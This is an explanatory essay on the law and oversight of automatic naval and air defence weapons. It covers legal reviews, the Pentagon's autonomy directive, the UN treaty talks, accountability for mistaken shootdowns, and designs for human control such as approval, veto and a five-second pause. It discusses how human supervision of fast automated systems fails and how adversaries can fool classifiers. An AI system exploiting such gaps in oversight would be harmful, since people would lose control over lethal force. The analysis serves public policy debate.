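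"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. A captain with nine seconds doesn't have to radio the aircraft first, while one with several minutes, as on Vincennes, has time for more checks. The Protocol also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Someone therefore has to keep watching after the captain switches the setting on. A fast missile leaves that person very little time, so most of the precautions have to come earlier.

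The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. This objection is strong for a weapon used against vehicles in a town, where civilians come and go and a target's value can change within minutes. It is weaker for a weapon used against missiles over open water, because the captain can limit it to situations where the legal answer hardly varies.

These duties apply only during an armed conflict. In peacetime a ship may fire only in self-defence, and international air law generally forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. A captain would find it harder to justify automatic fire on a routine patrol than after an attack has begun.

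### Legal reviews of weapons

Before a new weapon reaches any captain, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the state developing, buying or adopting it to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the Protocol does not set a procedure, provide for inspectors or require states to publish the results. The United States has carried out similar reviews under its own rules since the 1970s.

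Whether an automatic weapon is lawful depends on where and how a crew uses it. A gun that fires at anything fast and approaching may be lawful on an empty ocean and unlawful beside an airport. A legal review is useful to a captain only if it specifies the conditions for lawful use, which then become operating limits. The lawyers also need error rates, which they can get only from tests, and testing is still incomplete for the latest version of Aegis.

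The Protocol doesn't specify when a software update turns an old weapon into a new one. A new display colour clearly needs no legal review, but a new filter that changes which objects the computer classifies as missiles probably does, because it changes what the weapon may hit. American policy requires legal reviews of modifications as well as new weapons.

Reviewers are also under pressure to work faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told departments in a memo he signed on 28 September 2026 to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information. He also barred the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The official announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department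 of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, gives the limit as "generally" 10 days and includes an instruction for departments to share completed reviews. Sharing reviews saves time and has little downside. The deadline is reasonable if good test data exist, but it could pressure lawyers to accept thin evidence.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on automatic weapons is the Department of Defense's 2023 directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group means, for example, a particular flight of enemy aircraft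 rather than all aircraft of one model.

Under these definitions, Aegis is autonomous in Auto-Special mode, because a doctrine statement describes a class of objects and no operator selects individual objects within it. It is semi-autonomous when a sailor chooses each track. The directive classifies a weapon that has both kinds of mode as autonomous.

The central requirement of the US Defense Department's autonomous weapons policy is that a weapon's design allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The policy doesn't define "appropriate". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and the same is true of the current version. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term because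 no single level of judgment suits every situation. A captain's decision to activate a tested doctrine statement can therefore count as the required judgment. But this flexibility makes it hard to say what would break the rule, a problem Hawley also found with the Army's undefined "positive human control" over Patriot.

Other requirements are easier to check:

- The military must test the weapon realistically, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures.
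- The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator.
- The controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.
- After changes to the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work.
- Developers must be able to reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

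The Patriot batteries of April 2003 would probably have failed the requirement about controls, because an officer who ordered launchers to "ready" did not realise that one would fire. But the directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and it rules out eliminating the risk by never firing.

Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the military uses it. Among other things, they check its safeguards, the test plans or results, and a legal review. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

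Human Rights Watch (2023) called this waiver a significant loophole. It also cited a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. That could mean nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or that the exemptions were broad. The Arms Control Association saw the 2023 text as a guide to getting approval as much as a restriction, because it states more clearly what developers must show.

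### The exemption for ships under attack

Systems such as Phalanx and Aegis can avoid the senior review because of an exemption for defensive weapons. The Department of Defense widened it in 2023:

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Anything except people | Equipment ("materiel") |
| Crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles | Weapons on board | Weapons on board or linked by a network |
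| Installations with people | Local defence | Local defence, including weapons located elsewhere |
| Uncrewed vessels and vehicles | Not covered | Covered |

In every case an operator must supervise the weapon. On crewed platforms and installations, the weapon must also be for local defence against "time-critical" attacks, which leave little time to respond, or "saturation" attacks, which involve more targets than the defence can otherwise handle. The 2023 text does not set these additional conditions for the defence of uncrewed vessels. An autonomous gun that protects an uncrewed boat is therefore easier to exempt from the review than one that protects 300 sailors, even though waiting for approval would put fewer lives at risk on the boat.

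The exemption's limit to equipment protects people less than it might seem, because the Pentagon's dictionary includes aircraft in its definition of materiel. The exemption therefore appears to cover automatic fire at a crewed jet.

Exempt weapons still have to meet the requirements on testing, legal review and human judgment. Commanders also need fresh approval to use them for another purpose, such as using a ship's exempt automatic mode to clear the sky for a bombing raid.

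The case for the exemption is that a ship's crew could die while waiting for permission, and that a weapon defending one ship can do harm only within a limited area. But the directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A supervisor with two seconds for each missile usually can't do that. If the Pentagon applied the definition strictly, some defences would lose the exemption in the attacks it was written for. The limits on targets and area therefore justify the exemption better than the supervisor does.

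### What changed in 2026

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy made faster adoption of AI the priority. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's aim of becoming "an 'AI-first' warfighting force". The strategy did not replace Directive 3000.09. In June the Associated Press still described the directive's 2023 version as current, in a report carried by Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

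That report covered a memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered Hegseth to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version by late November. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April without telling the public.

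Bloomberg obtained the April document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried its report. The new doctrine expects a move from humans in the loop to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI did not select or strike targets autonomously. Phalanx has been able to select and strike targets autonomously for decades, so the official's statement can be true only if "AI" excludes older, rule-based software.

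The Pentagon has also been slow to build the oversight that its directive relies on for weapons with AI. GAO found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were unfinished in April 2026, and that only three of the responsible office's ten posts were filled in February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The directive requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon can pass its senior review, but when GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, KJZZ reported. The sample was small, ten projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage and not all were weapons.

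Anthropic, an AI company, asked the Pentagon to guarantee by contract that it would not use the company's technology in fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans. Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use the technology in any way it considered lawful. He sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

### The UN talks

National policy binds only the country that writes it. Governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal.

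Drafts that government experts discussed in 2024 and 2025 described a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. A Phalanx in automatic mode fits this description. The drafts would have prohibited weapons whose effects people can't anticipate or control, and restricted others, for example by limiting their targets, area and time of operation. A careful captain already sets such limits, so a text like this would probably let navies keep their existing air defences. By November 2026 the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding.

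Bode and Watts think the talks have treated air defences too lightly. At least 89 militaries use them, and diplomats tend to assume that strict limits keep them under meaningful human control. Bode and Watts argue that over decades of practice governments have quietly come to accept a very small role for the operator, and that a treaty could adopt this low standard. They want international law to require that operators be able to scrutinise each target the computer chooses. Applied strictly, that rule would outlaw automatic defence against the fastest missiles, and few navies would accept that. They also want governments to disclose how crews use these systems in practice, which is an easier demand to meet.

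The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. A ship's gun that fires only at missiles would be restricted but not banned. About 100 states also support binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed treaty negotiations before the conference, and that Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

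The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. American delegations have argued that existing law covers these weapons and that automation can reduce harm to civilians. Russia has also maintained that existing law is sufficient.

China takes a different position. In a 2018 paper, it listed five features of the weapons it was concerned about: they are lethal, operate without human control for an entire task, cannot be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately, and can learn to act in ways people did not expect. Aegis has a key that stops it from firing, so it would fall outside this definition, as would nearly every other weapon in service. A ban on such weapons would therefore have almost no effect on navies.

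The Convention's Seventh Review Conference ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November, after a night of negotiation. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News, 2026) reported that Russia's procedural objections had forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week. The parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty remained possible, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026). The ICRC said that the conference had missed an opportunity.

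Supporters of a treaty could also pursue it through the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. In October, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations. States have negotiated outside the Convention before, banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia, China and India joined neither ban. A treaty without them could still influence what other countries buy, but it would leave some of the largest navies free to set their own rules.

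### Is nobody responsible?

Critics often claim that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible for their mistakes. The machine can't be punished, the operator did not choose the target, and the programmer was far away. The claim combines several kinds of responsibility that have different tests:

| Kind | Who answers | What has to be shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | The person who committed the crime | For a war crime, usually intent or knowledge | Prison |
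| Command responsibility | A superior | Subordinates committed crimes that the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | Prison |
| State responsibility | The government | Its forces broke an international obligation | Reparation, such as compensation |
| Dismissal from command | The officer in charge | Superiors have lost confidence in the officer | Loss of the post |

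The claim is most accurate for war crimes. If Auto-Special shot down an airliner because of a fault nobody knew about, no one would have intended to attack civilians. But a sailor who fired by hand in the honest belief that the airliner was a fighter would not normally be guilty of a war crime either. Automation moves the inquiry earlier, to what the captain knew about the settings, because a court could not ask what anyone believed about the airliner. A captain who knew that Auto-Special would fire at airliners with those settings and activated it anyway could be guilty. If the captain only suspected it, the answer is less certain, because courts and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime.

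Command responsibility doesn't fill this gap, because it makes superiors answer for crimes by their subordinates, and a computer can't commit a crime. National military law can cover more conduct. American military law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty, which requires no intent to harm anyone.

Courts can also convict people who did not fire the weapon. In 2014 a Buk air defence missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. In 2022 a Dutch court tried three men in their absence and convicted them of murder for their part in bringing in and using the launcher, although it could not establish who had pressed the button. The men could not claim the immunity that soldiers of a state have for lawful acts of war, so the case is only a partial guide to what would happen to a naval captain.

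States can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on flight 655, without admitting liability. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the International Court of Justice in 2023 over flight 752. By then, an Iranian military court had sentenced one commander to ten years in prison and nine other people to shorter terms, but many of the victims' families rejected the trial, saying it shielded more senior officials.

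Dismissal needs the least proof, since a navy can remove a captain without showing that anyone broke the law. It is also the easiest to keep private. The Navy has not said whom it held accountable for the Gettysburg shootdown, so outsiders cannot judge whether it did so fairly.

Responsibility can also be spread among so many people that no one seems to deserve much of it. In the Patriot shootdowns, engineers wrote the classification rules, the Army approved the training, commanders chose the settings, and a crew or an officer gave the last order. Written records of who approved each setting, and on what evidence, would make it easier to assign each of them a share of the responsibility.

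Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* argues that weapons that keep learning after deployment create a new accountability gap, because their behaviour can change after testing. Public accounts describe Aegis and Phalanx as following fixed rules, so this argument does not apply to their basic firing logic. If a weapon that did keep learning made a mistake, a captain could truthfully say that nobody could have predicted it. The state would still be responsible, but an individual would be at fault only if the law treated fielding or switching on such an unpredictable weapon as negligent in itself.

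## Which forms of oversight suit systems this fast?

Most governments agree that people must control the use of weapons, but few rules specify when a person has to act. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit the phrase "meaningful human control" with a "constructive ambiguity" that helped diplomats to talk, and add that someone still has to work out what it demands. Aviation and naval practice suggest six arrangements:

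| Arrangement | When the person acts | Time needed | Errors a person can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Before the action | About 5 s for an obvious choice, much longer for an ambiguous one | Any that the evidence at hand reveals |
| Veto | While the machine prepares or acts | The same, plus constant attention beforehand | Those that stand out in time |
| Minimum delay | During a fixed pause | The length of the pause | Obvious ones |
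| Limits fixed beforehand | Hours to months earlier | None during the attack | Those that someone foresaw |
| Instruction to obey | After the machine has chosen | About 5 s with TCAS II | Very few, such as a clash with a stall warning |
| Last-moment takeover | Until time runs out | None at the end | Any noticed before the takeover |

### Approving and vetoing

Requiring an officer's approval suits slow targets. A drone that needs nine minutes to reach the ship gives the officer time to compare the radar track with a camera image or a radio call. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), adds that people supervise better when they take an active part, for example by searching for the target themselves.

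A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that approval often fails because reviewers either repeat the machine's work, which gives up the speed that justified using it, or skip that work and can't tell whether the machine is right. One of its examples, which involves no weapons or AI, is Microsoft's use of engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems. American "escorts" entered the engineers' code changes to satisfy Pentagon restrictions, but they were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering.

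The article accepts that reviewers catch some errors, especially obvious ones that software makes and people would not. An officer with nine seconds to approve a shot at a Mach 2.5 missile can at most check quickly for errors of that kind. The article recommends slowing or narrowing a system until someone can review its decisions properly, or else admitting that the system is autonomous and designing its controls accordingly. Boulanin and colleagues likewise regard a weapon as effectively autonomous if its operator only approves the computer's choice without scrutinizing it.

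A veto lets the machine act at full speed and requires a person to step in only when something is wrong. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) gives three conditions for it to work: the operator must understand the situation throughout, have enough time to intervene, and have a working means of doing so. Automation bias weakens the operator's understanding of the situation. The moral buffer, the ICRC's term for operators shifting responsibility for a decision onto the machine, can weaken it too. An enemy who jams the link to a remote weapon removes the operator's means of intervening.

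One remedy is to divide the supervision among several people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for robots that people operate remotely:

people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

An uncrewed boat carrying a camera and a gun would need four people, including a safety officer, which removes much of the saving from taking the crew off. Adding observers also doesn't guarantee that someone will stop a mistaken shot. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that word of a possible mistake spread through Gettysburg's carrier group for almost five minutes without an order to stop. Each supervisor needs a defined job, and at least one needs both the authority to stop a shot on incomplete evidence and the habit of doing so.

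### Five seconds before firing

The ICRC suggested in 2019 that designers could guarantee the operator an alert and enough time to intervene before a weapon attacks. In a proposal for ARI, Viteznik calls on Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people and on "platforms", such as ships, aircraft and vehicles. Commanders could demand a longer pause, or waive the rule if operations required it. Systems that intercept incoming munitions would be exempt, including Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles against rockets and reacts within milliseconds.

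Viteznik chose a five-second pause, between the three-second minimum she takes from driving studies and an upper limit of about ten seconds. The upper limit comes from research in which position updates that arrived ten seconds late made targets significantly harder to identify. An officer who studies a live radar picture for ten seconds isn't relying on old data, so that research is weak evidence against a longer pause.

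The case for the rule is strongest when the target is slow. In Viteznik's example, a computer has identified a small attack boat approaching a carrier group with 94% confidence. At 40 knots, the boat covers about 100 metres in five seconds, so waiting adds almost no risk. But the pause may also achieve little. The officer would need to check whether the radio signal that the computer attributed to the boat came from it, which takes longer than five seconds, and the rule would not require any check during the pause.

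Viteznik replies that commanders can extend the pause beyond the five-second minimum. She accepts that pausing would be a disadvantage against an opponent who fires at machine speed, and says commanders could use the waiver in that case. But they may use it mainly when they feel rushed, which is when people are most likely to accept a machine's advice without checking it.

### One missile and a salvo

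In the earlier example, people had 57 seconds to decide about a Mach 0.9 missile and 9 seconds to decide about one at Mach 2.5. If the five-second rule applied to incoming missiles, the pause would leave them 52 and 4 seconds. But if the radar first detected the faster missile at 24 km instead of 28, the pause would use up all the time they had to decide.

For several missiles arriving together, the earlier example allowed 5 seconds to track them all and 5 seconds for each automatic launch. The cost of the pause then depends on whether the crew can review one missile while the ship prepares to fire at another:

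| | Launches possible at Mach 0.9 | Launches possible at Mach 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 12 | 2 |
| Crew reviews the next missile during each launch | 11 | 1 |
| Crew finishes each review before the launch begins | 6 | 1 |

With overlapping reviews, the ship loses only one launch, which is a small loss against the slower missiles but half of its defence against the faster ones. The supervisor would also have to judge a new missile every five seconds for almost a minute, a workload well above the level at which Cummings and Guerlain thought operators begin to perform worse.

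The exemption is therefore reasonable for fast missiles but too broad for slow ones. A crew facing a single Mach 0.9 missile has time for the pause but would not be required to take it.

### When the computer calls a jet a missile

Viteznik's exemption for shots at munitions would probably have covered all three of the mistaken Patriot and Gettysburg engagements, because in each the crew or the computer took the target for a missile. Viteznik means to exempt shots at real munitions, but when a crew fires, it can apply the exemption only to what it believes the target is. US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had fired at the Tornado in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

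On the Vincennes, by contrast, the crew thought the airliner was a fighter. The five-second rule would have applied, but the captain had already taken more than three minutes.

Viteznik writes that the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry put the time at about a minute (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). A five-second pause could have led the computer to reclassify the jet only if the jet's flight path changed soon enough. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so they had little reason to use the rest of the minute.

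The proposal would be more useful if the exemption depended on the time left, applying only when, say, fewer than 15 seconds remained before the last useful moment to fire. The computer can estimate the time left from the track's distance and speed, whatever label it has given the track. The Tornado would then have fallen under the rule, but the false ballistic missile track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 might not have, since ballistic missiles can leave so little time.

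The rule could also require a specific check during the pause. The Patriot battery lacked its own data link but could reach its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a better view of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The crew had time to ask the neighbouring battery, which might have taken 20 or 30 seconds.

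### Limits on target, area and time

Limits set in advance add no delay during an attack and still work when an enemy jams communications. ICRC (2022) recommends allowing autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, limiting how long, where and on what scale the weapons operate, and using them only where there are no civilians. It also recommends that people supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off in time. Bruun (2024), in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses scenarios to work out what such limits and requirements might be.

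Militaries already limit how they use weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. A SIPRI study cited by the ICRC found 49 existing weapons of this kind. Almost all of them operate under real-time supervision, and most defend ships, bases or territory against incoming projectiles for limited periods.

The ICRC distinguishes reliability from predictability to explain why testing alone is not enough. A landmine can be very reliable, because it explodes whenever something heavy enough presses on it, but the person who lays it can't predict who will step on it or when. Testing a ship's gun shows how reliably it fires at objects that meet its conditions for firing, while limits on where and when it operates help the captain predict which objects those will be.

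Each limit has a drawback. Suppose a captain reduces the firing radius in a doctrine statement from 15 nautical miles to 10. The circle's area shrinks by 56%, so if traffic is evenly spread, it contains 56% fewer harmless aircraft on average. But a Mach 0.9 missile takes 30 seconds to cross those 5 miles, so the system has 30 seconds less to fire at it automatically.

The more serious problem is that nobody can anticipate every case, such as an airliner diving after it loses cabin pressure. Boulanin and colleagues therefore insist that decisions made at earlier stages can't replace control at the time of use. They also recognise that a ship facing many missiles needs decisions at machine speed, and recommend stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings to make up for weak supervision. One such limit is to warn civil ships and aircraft to stay out of an area. This works better in the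 open sea than in a busy strait, where airliners and merchant ships have few other routes.

### Obeying the machine, or letting it take over

Pilots who must obey TCAS II give up most of their chance to catch a wrong instruction. Aviation regulators accept this because it is more dangerous when one crew follows the system and the other does not, as happened at Überlingen.

A duty to hold fire is easier to defend than a duty to fire whenever the computer recommends it, which would make a naval officer useless as a check. For example, a navy could require all shooting to stop for 30 seconds when any friendly unit calls "cease fire", unless the captain overrides the call. This might have spared Gettysburg's second target if someone had called quickly enough. With a single Mach 0.9 missile approaching, the hold would leave 27 of the 57 seconds, but a Mach 2.5 missile would leave too little time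 for the hold. An enemy might also imitate the call, so the rule would need an encrypted channel, and Gettysburg's own links were failing that night.

With last-moment takeover, which Auto GCAS uses, people keep control until only the machine can act in time. A ship could apply this to the Mach 0.9 missile by giving the crew the full 57 seconds, then firing at it automatically unless someone had objected.

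Waiting that long would leave no time for a second shot. With the interceptors from the earlier example, the ship would have to fire two together to match the success rate of firing one early and another only after a miss, which uses 1.3 on average. In this simplified case, giving the crew the extra time uses about 0.7 more interceptors per missile. That may be acceptable when one doubtful contact approaches near an airline route, but too many during a long attack.

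Automatic takeover is also riskier at sea than in a fighter. If the crew still can't identify the object when time runs out, the ship will fire at something that may be an airliner. A captain can restrict the takeover to conditions that no airliner in the area should meet, but it then depends on limits set beforehand.

### On the loop, or less need for speed?

In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded North America's missile and air defences, told a Senate committee that the military had to get away from "'human in the loop,' or sometimes 'the human is the loop'". FedScoop's *AI needs humans ‘on the loop’ not ‘in the loop’* reports that he wanted automated systems to act without waiting for approval while people supervised them. He pointed to hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre and may travel at 15 times the speed of sound, and to Chinese and Russian investment in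 AI.

He was discussing the defence of a continent, where distances are much greater than from a ship to its horizon. A missile at that speed covers 1,000 km in a little over three minutes. A person may have time to approve a response if sensors detect the missile that far away and the data arrive quickly.

O'Shaughnessy said the data arrived slowly because incompatible sensors kept their information separate. He wanted a network in which one sensor detects a threat and a weapon elsewhere engages it. Such a network could replace people, but it could also give them more time. By the horizon formula given earlier, a radar aircraft at 7,500 metres could detect a missile flying at 5 metres from up to 366 km away, if its radar were sensitive enough. A Mach 2.5 missile takes about seven minutes to cover that distance, compared with 32 seconds from the ship's own horizon. His evidence supports sharing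 data faster more clearly than removing human approval.

Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* argues that the US military has come to overvalue speed. It traces this to John Boyd, an Air Force colonel who taught that the side that observes, orients, decides and acts faster will win. Boyd based the idea on fighter pilots, who worked independently and could not be hacked. A cyberattack could turn a whole fleet of drones against its own side at once, while a single soldier's betrayal does only local damage. The article recommends slowing the adoption of AI that displaces human skill, keeping some older stand-alone equipment, and training crews to navigate, communicate and fight without networks.

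In CIMSEC's *Future Tech*, John Babick likewise wants AI on a destroyer to run on the ship's own hardware, because an enemy may cut the satellite link, and to show sailors the reasons for its advice. He also notes that watch crews may work six hours on and six off for weeks. Exhaustion may therefore make supervisors at sea less alert than those in experiments.

Skilled crews can't replace automation against a salvo, and the Dakota article concedes that where speed is critical, the military must risk highly automated systems. The disagreement with O'Shaughnessy is therefore mostly about what comes before the last minute, including whether a navy should depend on a single network to detect threats and tell friend from foe. Skilled people and separate equipment are most valuable at that earlier stage, because they can reveal the network's errors and keep working if it fails.

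### What transfers from aviation to war

Aviation safety depends on conditions that disappear between enemies but can partly survive among friendly forces:

| In civil aviation | Between enemies | Among friendly forces |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identify themselves | Each side hides or imitates others | IFF and data links do this when they work |
| Everyone knows the rules | Firing rules are secret | Units can share rules and practise together |
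| Investigators publish what went wrong | Each side conceals its failures | Allies can exchange findings |
| There is usually a low-risk default | Holding fire may lose the ship | A short hold is often affordable |

The right-hand column matters because the Patriot and Gettysburg errors all involved friendly aircraft. The Tornado inquiry found problems that an airline safety manager would recognise. The battery had not loaded one of the IFF codes that all coalition aircraft used, and planners had set the jets' return route without considering where the Patriot batteries were. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended testing every aircraft's IFF by radio after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for IFF failure. Neither measure would delay a crew under attack or help an enemy.

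The Tornado inquiry also worked much as a civil one would. British and American investigators shared information openly, and the Ministry of Defence published its summary 14 months after the accident. The US Navy was less open about whom it had disciplined over Gettysburg. A senior officer told The War Zone that he felt no obligation "to publish those results to the world". Keeping names private doesn't prevent learning, and aviation's confidential reporting system depends on it. Secrecy about equipment faults does more harm, because Gettysburg's IFF problem affected other ships whose crews needed to know about it.

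Civil safety standards are harder to apply to weapons. The ICRC points out that each pilot must be able to disconnect the autopilot quickly and that factories put robots behind barriers. It argues that standards for human control of weapons should be at least as strict. Aegis's firing key and a declared exclusion zone at sea serve similar purposes. But civil failure rates apply only when nobody is trying to cause a failure. An enemy who has found a case that a system gets wrong may be able to make it fail every time, even if it fails only once in a million ordinary encounters. Researchers at MIT, for example, made a plastic turtle that image-recognition software classified as a rifle.

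The biggest difference is in the default. An unnecessary TCAS climb rarely hurts anyone, so designers can tolerate many false alarms to prevent one collision. At sea, both errors can kill. Suppose that wrongly firing at an object would kill F people and wrongly holding fire would kill S sailors. Counting only lives, firing is the better choice if the probability that the object is a missile exceeds:

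F/(F + S)

If a hit would kill 37 sailors, as on USS Stark, the threshold for firing is 5% for an object that might otherwise be a two-seat jet and 89% for one that might be an airliner with 290 people on board. This crude calculation assumes that every missile left alone hits and that every shot works, and a captain can't legally decide by counting lives alone. But it shows that no single default suits every ship, because the right one depends on what else the object could be. A captain can often learn that in advance from airline timetables and the carrier's flight schedule.
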